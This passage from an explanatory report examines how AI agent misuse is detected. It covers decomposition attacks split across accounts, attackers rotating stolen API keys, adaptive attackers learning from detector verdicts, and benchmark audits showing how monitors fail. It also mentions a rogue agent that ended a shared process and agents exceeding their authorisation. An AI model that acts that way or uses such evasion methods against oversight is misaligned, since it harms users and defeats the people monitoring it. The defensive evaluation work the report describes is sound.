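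The study's theoretical defender has the full history, exact labels for the linkable groups, unlimited computing power, and perfect knowledge of what each request would provide. The only thing it doesn't know is who combines the answers. Whether it can stop an attacker who tries only once depends on how honest users behave. If people who need a certain function nearly always ask from long-standing accounts, a request for it from a new account stands out, and the defender can block it while blocking few honest users. If honest requests also tend to come from new accounts, blocking more attacks means blocking more honest users.

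In the second case, the defence is weak. The study's 91 tasks need about four operations each. If the service may block no more than 1% of honest requests for these operations and can't tell the attacker's requests from honest ones, it also blocks each of the attacker's requests at most 1% of the time. All four then get through at least 96% of the time. If the attacker makes a second, independent attempt, at least one of the two succeeds in more than 99.8% of cases.

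Attackers who retry can also use each verdict to learn something about which accounts and requests the service lets through. In one experiment, an attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one that learned from allowed and blocked requests succeeded 99.4% of the time.

The researchers then tested ten policies on the 91 tasks and 11,393 benign requests for the same operations. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of those benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

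All the language-model baselines in these tests used a model with 2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A larger model would probably recognise related requests better, so the tests may understate how well a good monitor can do when some accounts can be linked. But one of the ten policies had an exact list of what each request provided, and it also failed. A better model couldn't overcome the theoretical limit either, because the proof assumes an ideal defender that recognises every operation perfectly.

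### What remains detectable

A service can still detect a request that looks harmful by itself, or any series of steps the attacker keeps on one account. It can also look for accounts with similar requests, timing or routing. The study adapts an earlier defence of this kind, which groups similar conversations across accounts and sends suspicious groups for closer examination. Such a group may be one attacker or a class of students doing the same homework, so it is a better reason to review the accounts than to ban them.

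Large campaigns leave more of these clues. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to operators it linked to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The operators allegedly aimed to train Alibaba's models on Claude's answers. At the peak, each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, which gives an investigator far more to compare than four requests from four accounts.

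Beyond that, the service needs information from outside the traffic. The study suggests reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, and control over how people use the answers. An organisation that runs agents for its own staff already has some of these, because employees usually can't create many new logins. The limit therefore applies mainly to providers that serve the public.

### The campaigns in Anthropic's September report

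Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who kept their own records between sessions. Anthropic describes one group, which it calls GTG-10007, as Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them university students. The group targeted about fifty organisations, took student data from an education-technology company, and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

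A lead agent divided the work among many subagents that ran in parallel. The group saved target lists, stolen passwords, progress notes and standing instructions, so a new session could continue where an earlier one had stopped. A detector that kept no record of earlier sessions would have had less context than the agents it was checking.

These saved records could also help a defender. If an agent loads a list of targets and stolen passwords at the start of a session, they become part of that session's trace, and a session monitor may recognise them without linking the session to earlier ones. DecompBench's subtasks give a monitor less evidence because each one comes without the history of the others.

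An account does not reliably identify a person, as another attacker in the report, GTG-50029, shows. This French-speaking hacktivist searched public software containers for exposed API keys, the codes that let a customer's programs use Claude. The attacker's software switched among the stolen keys, so its requests mixed with those of the legitimate owners. A defence that groups requests by key would combine the attacker's history with the owner's, and might attribute the attacker's requests to the owner.

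Anthropic banned the accounts it associated with GTG-10007 and says it disrupted every operation in the report. The report covers the cases Anthropic found and considered most notable, so it shows that attackers use these methods but not how common those methods are or how many attackers went unnoticed.

### The dispute over keeping records

Linking sessions requires keeping data that many customers want deleted immediately. In March 2026, Anthropic finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Its 30-day retention rule for the most capable models took effect on 9 June and applied to organisations that had previously used Claude with zero data retention.

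Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, defends the rule by arguing that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange and immediately deletes it can't connect those tasks. The argument supports keeping data for some time, but as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes, Anthropic doesn't argue that it has to be 30 days.

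In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz writes that Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. When a new company stores a bank's or law firm's data, the bank or firm has to notify clients, change contracts, and carry out more internal checks. Some of the material is legally privileged or could move share prices, and only certain people may read it. Many of these customers already monitor their own staff, so they objected less to the monitoring than to outsiders reading the records.

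Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer stores prompts and responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with keys it controls. Metz reports that the 30-day requirement remains, but the customer can now hold the data. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials.

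When a scan finds something, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that this file lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and has seven days to respond. Anthropic receives an alert but can't read the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) connects the system to the fifty-organisation campaign, though Anthropic announced the system nine days before it published its account of the campaign.

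The arrangement suits misuse by an employee, because the alert goes to colleagues who can check what the employee's job allows. It also suits stolen keys, since their owner can best tell which requests it didn't make. It is much weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the customer would be investigating itself, although Anthropic would still learn that an alert had occurred.

The scans cover only part of what agents do. Abdullahi lists several exclusions, including uploaded files, the containers in which Claude runs code, and session data from Claude Managed Agents. An organisation that uses those features would need its own records to follow an attack through them. Separate storage for each customer probably also makes it harder to link the activity of an attacker who uses keys stolen from several companies.

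Any fixed retention period also leaves a gap. If the six steps of the customer-record theft came a week apart, the last would come 35 days after the first, and a 30-day store would have deleted the opening search before the final share. The store would still hold the export, so the joined rule would flag the share, but the rule would miss a thief who waited five weeks between the export and the share.

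A firm could reduce the gap by deleting the transcripts after 30 days and keeping a much smaller record, such as Magnet's list of components, for longer. That would expose less private text. But a reviewer who received a flag six months later would know only that the user had obtained a password form, and couldn't check whether it was for a phishing kit or the company's own website.

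## How detectors are tested

Whether reviewers can act on a detector's flags depends largely on what share of them are false. Published tests often make that share look much smaller than it would be in practice, because attacks are common in the tests but rare in real traffic.

### One harmful session in ten thousand

In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the intent monitor caught 95.6% of decomposition attacks at a threshold that flagged up to 10% of benign sessions. If a service ran a million sessions a month and 100 of them were harmful, the monitor would, at exactly those rates, flag about 96 harmful sessions and about 100,000 benign ones. At five minutes each, reviewing one month's flags would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

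In general, if a share $\pi$ of sessions is harmful, and the detector has recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

In this example, precision is about 0.1%. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to one benign session in about 10,500.

If a detector raises no false flags in *n* benign sessions, its actual false-flag rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 31,000 benign sessions with no false flags, and the benchmark's main decomposition set has 583.

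Security teams had this problem long before AI agents. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of the exceptions that teams add to noisy detection rules, credits the calculation to Axelsson's work on intrusion detection. It also cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

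Precision also changes a great deal with small differences in how common attacks are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of an impersonation defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of benign interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. If 0.1% are attacks, the same arithmetic gives about 8%. Since nobody knows the true share exactly, the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of shares. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be more common. A firm could, for instance, run its most sensitive detector only on payments to new accounts.

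### What balanced test sets hide

Many tests use about as many harmful sessions as benign ones. The next table shows the results of the same detector, with a recall of 95.6% and a false-positive rate of 10%, on a balanced test and on the service with a million sessions.

| Measure | 1,000 harmful, 1,000 benign | 100 harmful, 999,900 benign |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.5% | 0.1% |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
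| Accuracy | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy of a detector that never flags anything | 50.0% | 99.99% |

F1 falls from 0.93 to almost zero on the real service, although the detector hasn't changed, because F1 includes precision, which depends on how common attacks are. Accuracy hardly changes, but on the real service it is lower than that of a detector that never flags anything. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead of F1, because neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends on how common attacks are.

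A fixed false-positive rate can still mislead if testers choose the threshold after seeing the results. If they adjust it until the detector flags 50 of 500 benign test sessions, the rate on those sessions will be 10%, but the rate on new sessions may be higher. The testers may also pick, from several thresholds that meet the limit, the one that happens to suit the test attacks. When Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on separate benign sessions instead, the share of decomposition attacks with a well-timed first flag fell by about 12 percentage points on average with Gemma as the monitor.

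### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, Snowflake published a review of 610 internal sessions that its detector had flagged. Reviewers read the original requests, the agents' actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcomes.

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
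| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision on these sessions was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how many of the unresolved cases are real detections. Precision for misuse alone is probably lower, because the confirmed cases include agents that went beyond what the user asked for. Most of the authorised work was security review, troubleshooting, permission checks and similar tasks that use the same commands as an attack.

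Snowflake reported these figures itself and cautions that they don't measure accuracy in production. Recall can't be calculated from them, because the reviewers looked only at sessions the detector had flagged. In the same post, Snowflake reports an accuracy of 98.2% for a fast model but doesn't say what share of the cases were harmful. If fewer than 1.8% were, a program that never flagged anything would have been more accurate.

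In an earlier trial, Snowflake did look for misses. It ran the detector on about 12,000 traces from engineering staff, and three language models independently read every trace, including those the detector had passed. People reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. The detector flagged three users. One case was a rogue agent that had ended a process for everyone in a shared cloud workspace, and the other two were ordinary software development that resembled network scanning. Snowflake doesn't report how many harmful traces the detector missed. The method would also overlook any trace that all three models misjudged in the same way.

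Random sampling is another way to look for misses, but it works poorly when misuse is rare. If reviewers read 1,000 of Snowflake's unflagged traces and found nothing harmful, the true share of harmful traces could still be about 0.3%. With 18,000 traces a day, that would be 54 missed daily, more than the detector flags. A firm can instead stage attacks and count how many the detector catches, though this measures recall only on attacks its testers thought of.

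### The October 2026 audit

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) is the most detailed study of these problems. It covers injection rather than misuse by the user, but many of its findings are about how researchers test detectors and should apply to misuse as well.

Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven published evaluations, including those of Agent-Sentry and of Zavrak's content-based detector. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no study varied that share. Six studies didn't test their detector on data from a second source. Only one of the eleven tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it. The researchers found the studies through targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed some.

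They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They compared several kinds of detector:

- The behaviour classifier uses ten features, such as the number of calls and the length of tool results, but no tool names.
- The combined classifier also counts how often the agent called each known tool.
- The sequence network is a small neural network that uses the order of the tools along with the ten features.
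- The step network converts the text of each step into numbers and scores the sequence.
- The word classifier scores the words and word pairs in the whole trace.
- AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, asks a language model whether each action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. It needs no training, and the researchers ran it on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Tests with rare attacks

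The researchers set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. For AlignmentCheck, they used its own yes/no verdicts. They then calculated what precision would be if 2% of sessions were attacks.

| Detector | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour classifier | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
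| Combined classifier | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

Despite its AUC of 0.879, the combined classifier would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks, which is still a high rate. If one session in ten thousand were an attack, the same formula gives a precision of about 0.04%, or one true alert in every 2,500.

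Precision also depends on which benign sessions are in the test. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. The authorised work in Snowflake's review is a real example. The combined classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A test without hard negatives would therefore make a detector look much better than it is.

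### Tests with unseen tools

Organisations regularly give their agents new tools, so a trained detector will encounter tool names that weren't in its training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding a growing share of tool names from the detectors at test time.

| Detector | AUC, all tools known | AUC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
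|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour classifier | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined classifier | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The sequence network was the best of the three detectors when it had been trained on every tool and the worst when all the tools were new. The ranking reversed when about half of the tool calls used unknown tools. A firm that picked the best detector from a standard test could end up with the worst one after replacing its software.

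This happened because the training data contained no unknown tools, so training never adjusted the part of the network that handles them. That untrained part made the network more likely to label harmless sessions as attacks. When the researchers also hid some tool names during training, the network's false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% regardless of how many tools were new. Its AUC still fell, but only to 0.794.

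Thresholds can fail even without this flaw. The step network has no special input for unknown tools, and its false-positive rate was 0.1% in the standard test. When it was trained without one kind of work and tested only on that kind, its false-positive rate rose to 10.6% for web browsing, and its recall fell to 34.5% for banking. An operator who moves a detector to new work should therefore recheck the threshold on local sessions.

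These tests are hard because AgentDrift's five kinds of work share no tools. In a similar test on AgentDojo's recorded runs, the ranking of the behaviour and combined classifiers didn't consistently reverse.

### Tests on another benchmark

Performance fell most when the researchers trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on 2,686 AgentDojo runs. The AUC of every trained detector fell to between 0.473 and 0.520, about the same as guessing. The same kinds of detector reached 0.741 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo runs were possible to classify.

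The word classifier's AUC was 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, but 0.520, close to chance, when trained on one and tested on the other. On AgentDrift, it had learned the templates of the program that wrote the sessions. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training sessions and under 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the benign ones. A detector can therefore do very well on either dataset without learning anything about how a hijacked agent behaves.

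AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUC of 0.930 on Llama and 0.934 on Claude. It judges only whether each action serves the user's request and doesn't receive the tool results, which contain the attack phrases. Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate the prompt, so these scores may be somewhat optimistic. At a 2% attack rate, most of AlignmentCheck's alarms would still be false, with a precision of 9.6% on Llama and 32% on Claude.

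*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports an independent test of fifteen detectors that screen tool results for planted instructions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, an older benchmark, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its published training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. PIGuard also gave its highest score to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated, which contains no instruction.

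Liu also compared AgentDojo with τ-bench, a test in which agents serve the customers of a shop and an airline. Detectors with many false alarms on one tended to have many on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but the correlation for detection rates was only 0.28. A firm can measure false alarms on its own traffic fairly easily, but measuring how well a detector would catch attacks there is much harder because the firm has few attacks to test it on.

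### What a trace must record to test history rules

Another problem for session-history rules is that recorded sessions often lack the events the rules need. Kekatos and colleagues checked three sets of recordings for these events.

| Information in the trace | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| The recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
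| The object of the action, such as a file | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Clock times | None | None | None |
| The system's state before and after | None | None | None |
| Whether the action can be undone | None | None | None |

Without approvals or clock times, a test can't show whether rules that depend on them work better than a list of forbidden actions.

The approvals are missing mainly because of how the sessions work. AgentDojo allows the user only an opening message, while STAC averages 2.61 user messages per session. Kekatos and colleagues searched STAC's messages for words that grant permission and found some in 39 of 483 sessions. The words came before the harmful step, where a rule could have used them, in only 3 of those sessions (0.6% of the total).

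τ-bench shows that a benchmark can do better. Its policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes a record, and the customer sends about seven messages per session. In 1,039 of 1,980 recorded sessions, or 52.5%, the customer gave permission before the change. Each of these messages answered one in which the agent had called no tools, so the customer was responding to a proposal.

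τ-bench doesn't label any sessions as attacks, so it can't measure detection. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its style of conversation with AgentDojo's attack labels. A test of misuse would also need approvals from someone other than the user, because the approvals in τ-bench come from the customer.

They also propose recording twelve fields for every event. The next table shows these fields for the office manager's payment to the plumber, with invented values.

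| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 3 June, 14:05 |
| Actor | The office agent |
| Tool | The bank's transfer function |
| Action | Payment |
| Object | The plumber's invoice |
| Recipient | The account number on the invoice |
| Source | The email attachment that contained the number |
| Approval ID | The finance director's approval |
| Session ID | The manager's session that afternoon |
| State before | Invoice unpaid |
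| State after | Invoice paid |
| Trust domain | Outside email, not the firm's supplier records |

None of the three sets has the timestamp, approval ID, session ID, trust domain or either state field. The software that runs the agent could record all twelve fields when it makes a call. The list has no field for an amount, which the team's own proposal to tie each approval to an exact payee and amount would need. A test of misuse would also need the user's role, since the same payment may be part of one employee's job and forbidden to another.

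### A protocol for comparing the three methods

A fair comparison would run the blocklist, the request judge and the session-history rule on the same recorded sessions. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing study. Professional penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission, labelled 4,897 tool calls by agents doing the same kind of work and found that 7.7% went outside what the user had authorised. Eight language models then judged the same calls with five amounts of context, ranging from a general written policy to the full transcript. With only the policy and the call, recall was close to zero, because the limits of each job were in the user's request. The best judge had an F1 of 0.66. The experts' agreement with one another corresponded to an F1 of 0.78, which suggests that even careful labels contain some doubtful cases.

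Each harmful session should also have a benign twin with the same steps. In the invented customer-record theft, the twins differ only in whether the data protection officer approved the recipient. Twins with different permissions would test whether a detector can recognise authority, which the refused sessions that Pramod and colleagues built don't test. Twins are deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate will be higher on them than on ordinary traffic, and a test should report the two rates separately.

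The methods then need to be compared at the same false-positive rate. Testers can adjust the threshold of a judge that gives a score, but a blocklist or a fixed rule has no threshold. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) could not match rates for a Cisco scanner that checks tool descriptions against fixed patterns. The scanner caught 15.9% of harmful sessions and flagged 16.3% of the others. Three trained detectors caught at least 92% with a false-positive rate of no more than 5%, so the scanner was clearly worse. When the results are closer, testers can measure the rule's false-positive rate on separate benign sessions and set the judge's threshold to match it. They can do the same for the blocklist, which will probably have a lower rate than the rule.

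All these rates should count sessions, and each session should count only once, however many flags it gets. In Liu's tests, one detector flagged 30.1% of harmless tool results, but because an agent reads several results per task, 69.1% of harmless tasks had at least one flag. When Raghav set his leak detector's threshold by session, to stop at most one harmless session in twenty, it caught only 10 of 38 leaking sessions by the first leak.

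The time of the first flag matters because a correct flag can come too late. *AgentBouncer* reports a test in which a tool that supposedly checked code changes also deleted a system file. A competing monitor correctly identified the deletion and stopped the program, but the file was already gone. Llama Guard prevented the deletion, but only because it had refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the tool. A score that recorded only whether the file survived would have ranked Llama Guard above the other monitor. For sessions with many steps, testers could use the harm window that Pramod and colleagues define.

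Some of the tools and destinations in the test should be new to every detector. For a blocklist, testers could freeze the list on a certain date and test it only on hosts that appeared later. This would also prevent rules like those that matched made-up domain names in AgentTrust's benchmark. The people who write the session-history rules shouldn't see the test attacks.

Finally, the attacker should be able to adapt. Testers could give the attacker a fixed number of attempts, reveal the verdict after each, and report recall after the first and last attempts. Ordinary tests can miss large differences in how detectors perform against an adaptive attacker. Kekatos and colleagues' two versions of the payee rule had identical results until someone planted a false record. Abbasi and colleagues found that longer tool results in the attacked sessions cut the combined classifier's recall from 77%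 to 3%, though they didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have worked on an agent.

A second round should run live agents with each detector switched on, as AgentBouncer's test did, to measure how they respond to a block.

The next table shows which studies come closest to each condition.

| Condition | Studies that meet it at least partly | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same traces | Pramod and colleagues, Caldwell and colleagues | Blocklists and session-history rules |
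| Benign twins | Pramod and colleagues | Twins that differ in the user's authority |
| Equal false-positive budget | Pramod and colleagues, Liu, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* | Thresholds set on separate data in the main results |
| Counts by session | Pramod and colleagues, Abbasi and colleagues, Kekatos and colleagues | Enough benign sessions to measure very low rates |
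| Time of first flag | Pramod and colleagues, Kekatos and colleagues | Live agents that can respond to a block |
| Unseen tools and destinations | Abbasi and colleagues, for tools only | Destinations newer than the blocklist |
| An attacker who adapts | Kekatos and colleagues, for one kind of false record | Repeated attempts against all three methods |

None of these studies runs all three methods on the same sessions, and few include a malicious user. AgentBouncer is designed for trusted users, Liu and Abbasi and colleagues test injection, and Caldwell and colleagues test agents that exceed their instructions. Pramod and colleagues include a malicious user in their decomposition sessions, but those sessions are synthetic.
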